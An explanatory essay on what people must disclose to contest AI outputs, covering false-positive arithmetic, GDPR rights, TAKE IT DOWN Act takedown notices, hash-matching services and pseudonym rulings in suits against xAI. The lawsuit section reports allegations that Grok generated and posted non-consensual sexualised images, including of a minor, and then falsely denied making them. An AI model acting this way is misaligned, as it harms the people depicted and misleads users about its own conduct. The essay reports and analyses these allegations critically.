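# Contesting AI-Generated Harms When Rebuttal Requires Disclosure

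## Why disputing an AI output can cost privacy

Suppose a benefits office's automated check reports that a claimant lives with a partner she has not declared, but she actually lives alone. The easiest way for her to show this is to hand over six months of bank statements, which also reveal what medicines she buys, what she gives to her church and how often she pays a solicitor.

To contest an AI output is to challenge it, or a decision based on it, and seek correction, removal, reversal or compensation. The output may be a face recognition match, a fraud flag, a finding that a machine wrote a student's essay, a chatbot's statement about somebody's past, or a synthetic sexual image of a real person. The affected person is whoever the output depicts, identifies, accuses or describes. The operator is the company or public body that runs the system or acts on its output. Disclosure cost is the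 private information the affected person must reveal to contest the output, and what may follow from revealing it. For the claimant, that means the statements themselves and the second inquiry an official might open after reading them.

If she doesn't contest the false report, it stands and she may lose the benefit. Getting it corrected therefore means giving up some privacy, and the harm from doing so varies a good deal from person to person. Disclosing an address is far more dangerous for someone hiding from a violent former partner than for her neighbour.

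### Five points of disclosure

Disclosure can happen at five points in a dispute, though few disputes involve all five. A person can disclose information when they prove who they are, point to the harmful output, prove it false, or appear in a public forum. Disclosure can also happen long afterwards, when what they submitted is stored or published.

Many operators require people to prove their identity before anyone handles their request. Suppose a tenant-screening tool confuses Daniel with a namesake who owes money to three landlords. The company will not open the file until Daniel uploads his driving licence and a recent gas bill. It has a decent reason, since otherwise anyone could ask for Daniel's records. Sunstein (2024) accepts preventing intrusions on privacy as one legitimate purpose of "sludge", meaning paperwork and similar friction, though he finds most defences of sludge more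 attractive in principle than in practice. In Daniel's case, the check protects a file that mostly describes somebody else, and a company he never chose to deal with now holds his photograph, date of birth and home address.

A person disputing an output also has to tell the operator which output they mean, and this can link them to it. Suppose a teacher finds a fabricated sexual image bearing her face on a forum where nobody has named her. Her removal request has to identify the image and state that the face is hers, so the moderators then have a record linking her name to the image.

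Rebuttal evidence, the material offered to show that an output is false, can also reveal private information. For example, an insurer's image-analysis software places Omar's van at a collision on a Tuesday afternoon. His phone's location history shows that he was across town at the time, spending two hours at a fertility clinic. Using that record to clear himself would disclose a visit he had kept from his family.

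If the operator does not correct or remove the output, the dispute may move to a court or tribunal, where hearings are often public and filings often name the parties. Suppose a nurse sues a company whose chatbot told a few dozen users that she lost her licence for stealing drugs. Her claim repeats the allegation, a local newspaper covers the hearing, and a search for her name now brings up both the allegation and her denial.

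Winning a dispute does not undo the disclosure. For example, a student clears herself of a cheating accusation by submitting her drafts and a doctor's letter that explains a three-week gap in them. The university withdraws the accusation but keeps the appeal file, including the letter, for six years on a system that staff in several departments can search.

### Why innocence is hard to document

It is hard to prove that someone never did something. A single record, such as a payslip from an undeclared job, can prove that they did it, but no single record can prove that they never did, because the denial covers every occasion on which they could have done it.

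It is hard to prove that something didn't happen, so people usually prove something else that rules the accusation out. A man accused of being in a shop can document that he was somewhere else, and a student accused of using a chatbot can show how her essay grew sentence by sentence. The most convincing evidence of this kind is a record that a machine or a disinterested third party made at the time, in more detail than anyone would bother to invent. Bank records, location logs, message threads and document histories all fit that description, and they are private for much the same reasons that they are convincing. Relying on a friend's word instead would disclose less, but it would also be less convincing.

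In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) use the term "overruling evidence" for facts that a system did not consider and that would reverse its decision. If a system accuses a student of cheating when P(cheated | *X*) > τ, where *X* is the set of features it measures and τ is a threshold, overruling evidence *E* is anything that brings P(cheated | *X*, *E*) back below τ. Their examples are contemporaneous drafts, handwritten notes and a version history. They argue that decision makers should accept such material, based on the principle of total evidence, which holds that beliefs should take account of all available evidence. They also cite a result that new evidence can never lower the expected utility of a decision when the cost of information is negligible.

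The loss of privacy from disclosure is relevant to that last condition. The professor can read a version history in a few minutes, but how much privacy the student loses depends on what else is in the document, and the professor's calculation doesn't include that loss. Freiesleben and his co-authors also observe that overruling evidence reverses the usual roles, because the individual now has to explain why the new facts should change the outcome.

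An innocent person may also have no evidence to disclose. Someone who pays in cash, leaves their phone at home and deletes old messages has less evidence than someone who records everything, so habits that protect privacy make it harder to dispute an AI output.

How much this matters depends on the burden of proof, which determines who loses if a disputed fact is not shown. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes Australia's "robo-debt" scheme, in which the government spent four years matching welfare payments against tax returns and automatically raising debts from the results. The government was legally required to prove each debt, but its letters pressed people to prove that they owed nothing. An appeals tribunal overturned some of the debts, but the scheme continued, and many recipients never contested their debts. The government conceded that the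 scheme was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action.

### Why accurate systems flag many innocent people

Even a good system can put many innocent people in this position when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a system screens 100,000 people, of whom 100 are real targets, such as fraudsters. If it catches 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else, it flags 90 targets and 999 innocent people.

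| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Others | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The system classifies almost 99% of people correctly, yet only 90 of the 1,089 people it flags are targets, or about 8%. If a share *p* of the population are targets, and the system flags a share *s* of targets and a share *f* of everyone else, then the share of flagged people who are targets is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is one in a thousand, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Even cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.1%, leaves slightly more innocent people than targets among those flagged. With the original system, the share rises to 91% if one person in ten is a target. An operator that quotes only an accuracy figure omits the share of flagged people who are targets, which is the number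 that matters most to a flagged person. Statisticians call ignoring *p* the base rate fallacy.

Suppose the operator writes to all 1,089 people and clears anyone who sends convincing records. Suppose also that no target can do so, and that one innocent person in five has no such records or will not share them. About 800 innocent people clear themselves by disclosing private records, while about 200 remain on the list with the 90 targets. An operator that treats a failure to send convincing records as guilt would therefore be wrong about roughly seven in ten of the people still on the list.

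European states screen air passengers' booking records for signs of terrorism and serious crime. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm, Medlar and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that this screening would produce 500,000 false positives a year in the EU, assuming 99.9% accuracy. A human must review each automated match before the authorities act on it. Wernick and colleagues object that the EU's Court of Justice relied on this review without accounting for the base rate, and they note that the authorities may keep the screening criteria secret. Passengers who don't know why the system flagged them can hardly tell which facts would rebut the match.

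The same researchers surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland and found them willing to accept a false positive rate of 14.7% for air travel and 9.7% for sea travel. In the hypothetical above, the air travel rate would flag more than 14,000 innocent people to find 100 targets. The researchers suggest that high public trust in Finnish authorities may explain this tolerance, and wonder how well people can weigh privacy harms to others.

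The arithmetic applies to systems that search or screen many people, such as face recognition, data matching and AI-writing detectors. Deepfakes and chatbot fabrications harm people without screening them, but their victims have the same difficulty proving a negative.

### Four rights in European data protection law

In Europe a person can often begin with the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, of which the United Kingdom keeps its own version. Four of its rights bear on contesting:

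- **Access** (Article 15): a person may obtain a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them, by what practitioners call a subject access request.
- **Rectification** (Article 16): a person may require the organisation to correct inaccurate personal data about them.
- **Erasure** (Article 17): a person may require deletion of their personal data on certain grounds, for instance that the organisation processed it unlawfully.
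- **Contesting automated decisions** (Article 22(3)): where the GDPR permits a significant decision by solely automated means on the basis of contract or consent, the person may obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

An operator that has reasonable doubts about a person's identity may ask for more identification. None of the four articles specifies how much proof of an error the person must provide.

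### What researchers count as a cost of contesting

Academics study these rights under the name "contestability", but they have not agreed on what the word covers. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics, which had proposed contestability as one of eight principles. Some respondents saw it as an end in itself, others as a means to fairness or accountability. Their answers suggest a rough sequence: the person learns of the decision and of the chance to challenge it, receives an explanation, finds a pathway into a review, and gets a new decision. Most disclosure would happen on that pathway, but none of the submissions described what it might look like. Lyons and colleagues discuss four burdens: money, time, missing knowledge and the need to start the process oneself. The Australian framework treats privacy as a separate principle about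 how AI systems handle data, and nobody connects it to the appeal.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to regulating the systems themselves. They classify contestation schemes along two axes. The first runs from rules, which fix matters such as notice and deadlines in advance, to standards, which declare a right and leave the procedure for later. The second runs from schemes that offer only a procedure to schemes that also give the challenger substantive grounds. The choice between rules and standards affects how much the challenger has to reveal, although neither axis measures this. A rule can list the documents that an operator may request, whereas under a bare standard the operator draws up its own list. The right in Article 22, which Freiesleben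 and colleagues call "barely articulated" (a phrase they borrow from Kaminski and Urban), is close to a bare standard.

Writers who approach contestability through explanations of AI decisions mostly ask what the operator should tell the person. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) even defines contestability as providing information that someone can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. Freiesleben and colleagues are unusual in considering overruling evidence, which the person gives to the operator, but the burdens they weigh still fall on the decision maker: training extra models, exposing trade secrets, and answering what people send in. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) would put the burden on the operator to prove that its decision was fair. That should spare people some disclosure, unless the operator collects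 more data about them to meet that burden.

Public administration comes closer to a theory of disclosure cost. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides citizens' costs of dealing with the state into learning, compliance and psychological costs. *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) keeps the division. Learning costs come from finding out that a service exists and what it requires, compliance costs are the time and effort spent on paperwork and documentation, and psychological costs are emotional responses to the encounter. The claimant with the bank statements would bear all three in working out how to appeal, gathering the statements, and knowing that a stranger is reading them.

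This scheme has no separate category for privacy. The 2014 article treats forced disclosure as a psychological cost, giving the example of welfare claimants who must answer what they see as "private and unnecessary" questions about their sexual behaviour or a cohabitant's income. That category covers how disclosure feels at the time, but not later harms such as a leak three years afterwards or a former partner getting an address from a case file. These can happen even to someone who didn't mind the questions.

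The same article offers evidence that demands for personal information deter eligible people. Moynihan and colleagues report that fingerprinting applicants for food stamps lowered the share who completed an application, and that new demands for income documents reduced participation among people who qualified. They warn that studies rarely separate psychological from compliance costs, so inconvenience may partly explain the fingerprinting result. The findings also come from people claiming a benefit, whereas a person contesting a police match or a fraud accusation is trying to avoid harm. Moynihan has since written that the role of burdens is less well understood where the state restricts rights, although the higher stakes may well make their consequences greater.

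Who carries the burden is partly a political choice. In Wisconsin's public health insurance programme under Governor Tommy Thompson, the state told staff to look for verification data themselves before refusing an applicant who could not supply it, and forbade them to ask for data that the rules did not require. The ban reduced what applicants revealed. Having staff look for the data saved applicants paperwork, but the state could still learn the same facts from another source. Robo-debt also raised debts by matching one set of records against another.

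## Getting a sexual deepfake taken down

The teacher in the earlier example finds a fabricated sexual image bearing her face on a forum. The image is a sexual deepfake, a synthetic or altered sexual picture of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. In the United States, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) lets her ask the forum to remove it. The Act also made it a federal crime, under certain conditions, to knowingly publish such an image, but a conviction does not remove the image from a website. The removal duties took effect on 19 May 2026 and apply to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host what their users post, as well as sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. Email and broadband providers are exempt.

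A woman shown in a sexual deepfake does not have to prove that the picture is fake to have it taken down. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the removal duties, applies them to both real photographs and AI-made forgeries (FTC, 2026). The duties depend on whether the picture shows her and whether she consented to its publication. This spares her from having to provide particularly intimate rebuttal evidence, a comparison of the body in the picture with her own.

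Some pictures may still fall outside the Act. Congress defined a "digital forgery" as an image that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one, so a platform might refuse to remove a crude fake. The image must also show nudity or sexual conduct. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow, points out in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that pictures of people in bikinis or lingerie do not meet the definition. That would exclude the bikini deepfakes that the chatbot Grok produced in early 2026.

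### What the notice reveals

A valid notice must be in writing and have four parts.

| Part of the notice | What the platform learns |
|---|---|
| A physical or electronic signature | Usually her name |
| Identification of the image, with enough information to find it | Which sexual image she says shows her, and where it is |
| A brief statement of her good-faith belief that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information about consent | Her account of what happened, which may bring in a former partner, a pupil or an employer |
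| Contact details | An email address, phone number or postal address that reaches her |

Since nobody on the forum has named the teacher, her own notice may be the first document to link her to the picture.

Once the platform has a valid request, it must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies", and the FTC tells platforms that people need not report duplicates themselves. The victim therefore has to identify herself to that platform fewer times, although *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (Orrick, 2026) finds it unclear which efforts count as reasonable. She still has to send a separate notice to each platform where the image appears.

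A platform that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, paid to the government. The Act gives the teacher no claim of her own against the platform.

Congress set no rule on how long a platform may keep a victim's takedown notice, or on whether it may show the notice to the person who posted the image. But platforms have no duty to forward the notice, which matters a great deal if the poster is a former partner who does not know where the victim now lives.

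She can keep some of this information from the platform by acting through someone else. An authorised person, such as a lawyer or a friend, may sign the request and give their own contact details, and the Act does not expressly require her name. A friend who does this has to know about the picture and probably look at it. Pfefferkorn expects acting as an agent to become a growth industry. If it does, private firms would hold their clients' names alongside sexual images of them.

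### When the face is out of frame

Only an "identifiable individual", or someone acting for one, can send a notice. Congress defined the term as a person who appears "in whole or in part" in the image and whose "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic" is displayed. Distinguishing characteristics include "a unique birthmark or other recognizable feature".

A reviewer can compare a face with a public profile photograph. There is usually no public photograph of a birthmark on somebody's hip, so the affected person has to describe the mark or send a second picture of it. That picture would give a genuine intimate photograph to the company whose users circulated the deepfake. A doctor's letter would avoid the photograph but disclose a medical record. The Act does not require the photograph or the letter, and a platform could accept her statement that the mark is hers, but a reviewer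 who doubted the statement would have few other ways to check it.

Most deepfakes include the face because it ties them to a real person. The software invents the body or takes it from someone else. C.A. Goldberg, a law firm that represents victims, says it is unclear whether the Act protects a woman whose body appears beneath another person's face. She could hardly make a claim without pointing to some mark on her body, and strangers who saw the picture would not otherwise have known the body was hers.

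### Whether a platform may ask for identification

The Act neither requires people to send a passport or driving licence with a notice nor forbids platforms to ask for one. The 48 hours begin once a request is "valid", and *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026), a guide by the law firm ZwillGen, sets out two readings of that word. On the first, a request is valid once it contains the four parts. On the second, it is valid only if the image really is a non-consensual intimate image, so the platform has to make some assessment first.

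The first reading leaves little room for an identity check, because the deadline would pass while the platform waited for the document, but the second leaves more. A notice must include any relevant information that helps the platform determine that publication was non-consensual. A cautious platform might argue that this includes identity documents, although the phrase concerns consent. In another article, ZwillGen describes the notice's required contents as the means of verifying identity, which suggests that nothing further is necessary.

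The FTC's guide for businesses does not mention identity documents, but it asks platforms to consider how people without an account can easily send a request. A platform that delayed removal until the person sent a passport would risk the FTC deciding that the delay broke the law.

Victims may also have to identify themselves before they can submit a notice. Branum (2025) warned in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law* that some sites require an account to report an image, and that opening one may mean handing over sensitive personal information if the site verifies ages. The teacher could have to send a pornography site a scan of her passport to get a fake picture of herself removed.

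There are reasons to check a requester's identity. The American Action Forum, a think tank, objected that little stops a person from impersonating whoever is in the picture, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised platforms to build systems that verify claims thoroughly but quickly. But when an operator checks identity before releasing a tenant's file, it keeps private data from a stranger, whereas a successful removal request gives the requester no data. An identity check on removal requests would instead protect people whose lawful pictures an impostor might have removed. Their interest is real, but it seems a weak reason to demand a passport from everyone, especially when the face can be compared with a public photograph.

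### The first months of enforcement

In the week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. The FTC (2026) then sent warning letters to a dozen companies whose "nudify" tools turn photographs of clothed people into nudes and which appeared to offer no removal process. It gave them 48 hours to contact it about a plan to comply. In June the Department of Justice announced a criminal case involving websites that allegedly published AI-made intimate images, and seized their domain names, though ZwillGen notes that the case was brought under the Act's criminal provisions.

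If the forum ignores the teacher, she can complain to the FTC, as the agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (September 2026) advises. The FTC asks which platform she is reporting, where the image is and what happened when she tried to have it removed. One report can cover up to five images on the same platform, and someone else can file it with her permission. The FTC cannot remove the image itself, so her complaint puts a second account of it on file, this time with the federal government, in the hope of pressing the platform to act.

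There is less published evidence on how platforms handle notices. Indicator, a news outlet, reviewed the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026. It found some way to report a sexual deepfake on every one except Apple's App Store. Bluesky required people to log in first, and Indicator found no way to report on Twitch while logged out. Roblox told the outlet that it would provide a tool on its website from 19 May. Indicator checked whether people could request removal by the deadline, but not whether the platforms then removed anything.

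On the day the duties took effect, Pfefferkorn called on platforms to publish how many notices they received, how many they rejected, how long removals took and how many removals they later reversed. The Act doesn't require them to publish any of this. Her list omits how often platforms asked for more proof of identity, which would show the burden the process places on the people who use it.

An earlier study gives some reason to doubt that a form is enough. For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people who had reported non-consensual intimate images online. Participants described hostile, opaque reporting systems that seldom led to meaningful action, and many had to fit a complicated history of abuse into a narrow set of menu options. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are, and the interviews predate the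 48-hour duty.

### Copyright notices, the older route

Before the Act, copyright was among the strongest legal tools for removing an intimate image. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), a US website can lose its protection from liability if it ignores a copyright holder's valid notice to remove infringing material.

Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested how much the type of report affected removal on X. They used AI to create realistic nude images of five invented people and posted 50 of them through ten new accounts. They reported 25 images as copyright infringements and 25 under X's policy on non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, but none of the others within 21 days. It also temporarily suspended the five accounts reported for copyright infringement and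 took no action against the other five.

The contrast could hardly be sharper, but the study tested only one platform and used pictures of people who do not exist. The University of Michigan School of Information announced that the study would appear in conference proceedings in October 2026, but the researchers ran it in 2024 or earlier. No federal law then required X to act on a nudity report, so the study does not show how X treats notices under the new Act.

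The quicker route also required more disclosure. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues explain in *A Law of One's Own* (2024) that a copyright notice contains the sender's legal name, address and contact information, which go to the user who posted the image, often the abuser. Copyright also usually belongs to whoever took the photograph or made the recording. The teacher might have a claim if the forger started from a selfie, but probably not if he used a school portrait.

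A copyright notice can also become public. Google and some other companies send copies of the notices they receive to Lumen, a research database at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Lumen usually redacts street addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, but the sender's name may stay visible beside the names of the sites in the complaint. Anyone who looks up the teacher could then learn that she had tried to remove something from a pornography site.

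Qiwei and colleagues used the same database to study how well the law worked beyond X. They followed 70,502 web addresses from 1,564 notices about intimate images. Most of the notices came from performers protecting commercial work. Websites had removed only 4% of the addresses after 48 hours, and more than half were still accessible after 60 days. Smaller web hosts accounted for most of the infringements in the researchers' wider sample, which may explain why X's 25-hour removals look exceptional. A person could therefore give her name and address to an abuser and still find the picture online two months later.

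### False claims and the missing counter-notice

Under copyright law, a user whose post has been removed can file a counter-notice, and the platform can then restore the material unless the claimant goes to court. The Take It Down Act has no such procedure and no penalty for requests made in bad faith. A platform that removes an image in good faith is immune even if the image later proves lawful, but Perkins Coie's *Another Take on the TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes that a platform has no matching protection when it refuses a request in good faith. The safest course for a busy platform is therefore to remove whatever people report.

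Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that non-consensual intimate imagery is a serious and gendered harm, but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Pfefferkorn is especially worried about sex workers, queer and trans people, and political speech. Donald Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the bill for himself. The Act's immunity for platforms covers only removals based on facts or circumstances that make the unlawful publication "apparent". ZwillGen infers that platforms should assess the facts to some extent, but the statute does not specify how much.

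According to Perkins Coie, supporters reply that the law should err on the side of removal because the consequences of leaving an image up are so serious. This argument has considerable merit, since a platform can restore a picture it removed by mistake, but within a week other users can copy a sexual image too widely for it to be recovered. The argument is weaker for a satirical image removed in the last days of an election, when restoring it a week later may be useless. It also assumes that platforms will restore images they removed by mistake, which the Act does not require.

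A counter-notice process modeled on copyright law could itself force a victim to reveal her identity. If the man who posted the teacher's picture objected, she might have to sue him to keep it offline, and court papers would normally include her name. An appeal that required the poster to show consent would make him disclose first, but a performer whose consensual work had been taken down might then have to produce a contract with her legal name on it. Penalties for knowingly false requests seem a better starting point because they don't require an honest person to reveal anything more when she sends a notice.

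### Names in European notices

Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's regulation on online platforms, requires hosting services to provide a way to report illegal content. A notice should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, confirm the sender's good-faith belief that the notice is accurate, and include the sender's name and email address. According to the preamble, senders are asked to identify themselves in order to prevent misuse.

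Article 16 waives the requirement to give a name and email address only for notices about child sexual abuse offences. A 17-year-old can therefore report a sexual deepfake of herself without giving her name, but the waiver would not cover her 19-year-old sister reporting one made by the same person. The older sister probably needs privacy nearly as much.

The regulation requires a timely and diligent decision but sets no 48-hour limit. It gives the poster more protection than American law does. The service must explain a removal to the poster, and many platforms must also offer an internal complaint procedure. Under Article 17, the explanation can reveal who sent the notice where strictly necessary.

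### Matching copies without sending the image

Some services can help platforms find an image without learning the name of the person in it. They rely on a hash, a short code computed from an image, by which a platform can recognise copies. StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL runs for adults, works as follows:

1. The teacher opens the StopNCII website and selects the picture on her own phone or computer.
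2. Software on her device computes the hash. For photographs, StopNCII uses a method called PDQ, which shrinks the picture to a small grey grid and measures its broad patterns of light and dark. It turns 256 of these measurements into ones and zeros, depending on whether each is above or below the median.
3. The device sends the 256-digit code to StopNCII, and the picture stays where it is. She receives a case number with which to follow her case.
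4. StopNCII shares the code with participating platforms, which compute codes for the pictures on their own services.
5. Each platform counts the positions at which two codes differ. Unrelated pictures differ at about 128 of the 256 positions, and PDQ's developers suggest treating 31 or fewer differences as a match. The platform can then check the matching picture against its rules and remove or block it.

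The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, runs a similar service for images of people under 18. It is also called Take It Down, but it is older than the Act and separate from it. Users can stay anonymous, and here too only the hash leaves the device.

Using these services discloses far less than sending a notice, but it has less legal force. A hash arrives without a signature, a statement or contact details, so it is probably not a valid request under the Act and would not start the 48 hours. Participating platforms act on hashes voluntarily, and the FTC only suggests that platforms consider hashing the images they remove and sharing the hashes with StopNCII or NCMEC. The teacher also needs a copy of the picture to compute a hash, so she cannot use these services if she has only heard that a picture is circulating in a private group.

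An earlier system, which Facebook piloted in Australia in 2017, required much more disclosure from people who feared that someone would post their intimate pictures. They filled in a form with the country's online safety regulator, then sent the picture to themselves over Facebook's Messenger. A trained Facebook employee looked at it and created the hash, so people had to show a stranger the image they wanted nobody to see. Facebook defended the human review as a guard against false reports. Computing the hash on the user's device removes that early check, but a platform can still review any matching picture that appears on its service.

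PDQ can still match an image after resizing or mild compression, but heavy cropping or mirroring can change enough of the code to prevent a match. Qiwei and colleagues observe that people can easily re-upload edited versions that get past such filters. The Act's duty to look for copies does not clearly cover those versions either, since it applies only to identical ones.

A hash describes the layout of one picture, not the person in it, so a newly generated image of the same face in a new pose won't match. Pfefferkorn warns that victims who have to request each removal may struggle to keep up when AI can rapidly produce many distinct images. A platform could catch more of these images by searching for the teacher's face, but she would have to give it a biometric template, and the platform would have to scan everyone else's faces.

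## Suing over sexual deepfakes without giving one's name

The Take It Down Act gives the teacher no claim for compensation. If she wants money from the company whose software made the picture, or a court order that the company change the software, she has to sue. Rule 10(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the title of a complaint to name all the parties, and the public can search federal court files by party name. Suing would therefore identify her publicly, which nobody on the forum had done.

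US judges sometimes let a plaintiff sue under a pseudonym such as Jane Doe. In July 2026 a federal judge in California allowed this in a proposed class action over sexual images made by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). xAI had asked the judge to make the plaintiffs use their real names.

### The claims against xAI

A woman in South Carolina filed the case on 23 January 2026 in the San José division of the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *DOE v. X.AI Corp. et al* lists it as number 5:26-cv-00772, before Judge P. Casey Pitts. According to her *Class Action Complaint* (2026), she posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on the social network X on 2 January. The next morning she found that Grok had altered it to show her in a revealing bikini and posted the result publicly. She reported the picture several times a day, and X removed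 it on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it. She also complained to Grok, which apologised but denied that it had made the picture or could make pictures.

She asks to represent everyone in the United States whom Grok has shown in a sexualised or revealing deepfake without their consent. Her claims include defective design, negligence, public nuisance, defamation and the use of people's likenesses to sell Grok. Her lawyers argue that each person's losses are too small to justify the expense of suing alone. A class action can also reduce disclosure, since a few representatives give evidence for people who may never have to come forward. But anyone who wanted a share of a settlement would probably still have to show that they appeared in one of the pictures.

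KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes the allegations of three more plaintiffs who have joined her. Ohio Doe says Grok posted at least six altered images of her in two days. New Jersey Doe, a man, found two altered versions of a shirtless photograph he had posted. South Carolina Roe learned in February that her father faced charges related to child sexual abuse material, and she alleges that he used Grok to sexualise images of her as a minor. xAI is contesting the case, and the allegations remain unproven.

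Roe's claim concerns images of her as a child, but it is separate from a suit that three other plaintiffs, two of them minors, brought against xAI. They filed their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in the same court on 16 March (No. 5:26-cv-02246). Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, later added two plaintiffs and a second defendant, the image-model company Stability AI. AFP's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) reports that another anonymous plaintiff sued xAI in August, alleging that Grok had generated new abusive material from decades-old images of the plaintiff's abuse.

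### Why xAI wanted real names

By 18 May 2026 xAI had asked Pitts to require the plaintiffs in the first suit to use their real names. It argued that the case involved no compelling privacy interest, that pseudonyms would complicate witness interviews and raise its costs, and that the public had an interest in knowing who the plaintiffs were. *Nudified deepfake victims in suit against xAI can remain anonymous*, a summary of the ruling on the law blog Internet Cases, reports these arguments.

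xAI also filed a separate motion against Roe. Mealey's' *Entities Behind Grok AI Contest Need For Pseudonymity In Deepfake Suit* (2026) describes a reply brief, apparently from that motion, in which xAI argued that using her real name would follow the federal rules, serve the public interest and raise no privacy concerns. The last point is hard to accept. KQED reports that nobody shared the images of Roe on X, so naming her would alert strangers to pictures they might otherwise never have heard of.

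The worry about interviews is stronger. Suppose xAI wants to check whether the first plaintiff really missed work because of the picture. Its investigator would have to give her manager her real name and make sure the manager didn't repeat it. Publicity also brings forward witnesses unknown to either side. An acquaintance who had heard a plaintiff give a different account of events might contact xAI after reading her name in a newspaper, but would have no reason to if the newspaper called her Jane Doe.

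On 30 July Pitts let all four plaintiffs keep their pseudonyms, as Kim (2026) reported in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. He also denied the motion against Roe.

### Applying the pseudonym test

Federal courts in California decide whether plaintiffs may use pseudonyms under a test the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals set out in *Does I thru XXIII v. Advanced Textile Corp.* (2000). Garment workers on Saipan had sued over their working conditions and feared being fired and deported if their employers learned their names. The court held that plaintiffs may use pseudonyms when their need for anonymity outweighs the prejudice to the other side and the public's interest in knowing who they are. When plaintiffs fear retaliation, the judge considers how severe the threatened harm is, how reasonable their fear is and how vulnerable they are. In *Doe v. Tea Dating Advice, Inc.*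 (2025), the Northern District of California started from a presumption that parties use their real names, then applied the same balancing test.

Pitts found the threatened harm severe because the deepfakes could cause emotional distress and damage the plaintiffs' reputations and jobs. But the pictures existed before anyone sued, so the relevant harm is whatever publishing the names would add. It could add a great deal for the first plaintiff, because only a little over a hundred people saw her picture before X removed it, and many more could look for a copy if newspapers printed her name. She also says that nothing on the picture marked it as fake. Pitts found that disclosure could lead third parties to find and view the images, and accepted this danger as a separate ground for anonymity.

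He found the plaintiffs' fears reasonable because public critics of Grok's deepfakes had commonly faced harassment campaigns. This evidence was about other people, and courts do not always accept general hostility as enough. In *Doe v. Kamehameha Schools* (2010), the Ninth Circuit upheld a refusal to let four children sue anonymously over a school's admissions policy, despite threatening comments online. The law professor Eugene Volokh, writing in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) about a different AI suit, says that plaintiffs usually need to show a fear of violence, and that the danger must come from third parties who do not already know who they are. The Grok plaintiffs meet the second condition, since they fear strangers on the internet. Roe's pseudonym can protect her from people who read about the case, though not from her father, who knows her name. The plaintiffs less clearly meet the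 first condition, although *Advanced Textile* also recognised retaliatory mental harm.

The finding on vulnerability is specific to generative AI. Pitts reasoned that Grok could produce more deepfakes of the plaintiffs if people learned who they were. A user who knows a person's name can look for photographs, and one photograph is enough to make another deepfake. This factor would weigh less if Grok reliably refused such requests. xAI announced restrictions on 15 January 2026, but the original complaint alleges that the restrictions did nothing to stop the images in the United States.

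On prejudice, the judge found that xAI had not shown that pseudonyms would materially raise its costs. The pseudonyms applied only to public filings, so xAI could still learn the plaintiffs' names and question them. If pseudonyms risked biasing a jury, for instance by suggesting that the judge already believed the plaintiffs, he could instruct jurors to ignore the pseudonyms or require real names at trial. The plaintiffs therefore have no guarantee of staying anonymous through trial, and some might prefer a poor settlement to a trial under their own names.

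The public interest is the hardest factor to assess. Open courts let outsiders check whether a judge has a connection to a party or whether a plaintiff has brought similar claims before. In a class action, the people a plaintiff proposes to represent may also want to know who she is. But the public mostly needs to learn how xAI built Grok and how X handled complaints, and a pseudonym doesn't hide that information. The Ninth Circuit also considers the public's interest in having cases decided on their merits, which would suffer if people dropped sound claims to avoid publicity. The balance seems to favour the plaintiffs, at least before trial.

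### Judges who refused pseudonyms

A lawsuit's sexual subject does not guarantee the plaintiff anonymity. In February 2026, a federal court in South Carolina refused a pseudonym to a sales representative who was suing her employer over sexual harassment. According to Bloomberg Law's *Case* summary (2026), the court accepted that her allegations were sensitive but noted that she was an adult, had not sufficiently shown a risk of further retaliation, and was suing a private party that her anonymity could unfairly prejudice. The Grok plaintiffs are also suing a private company, but they had evidence of harassment by strangers, and the product at issue could repeat the injury.

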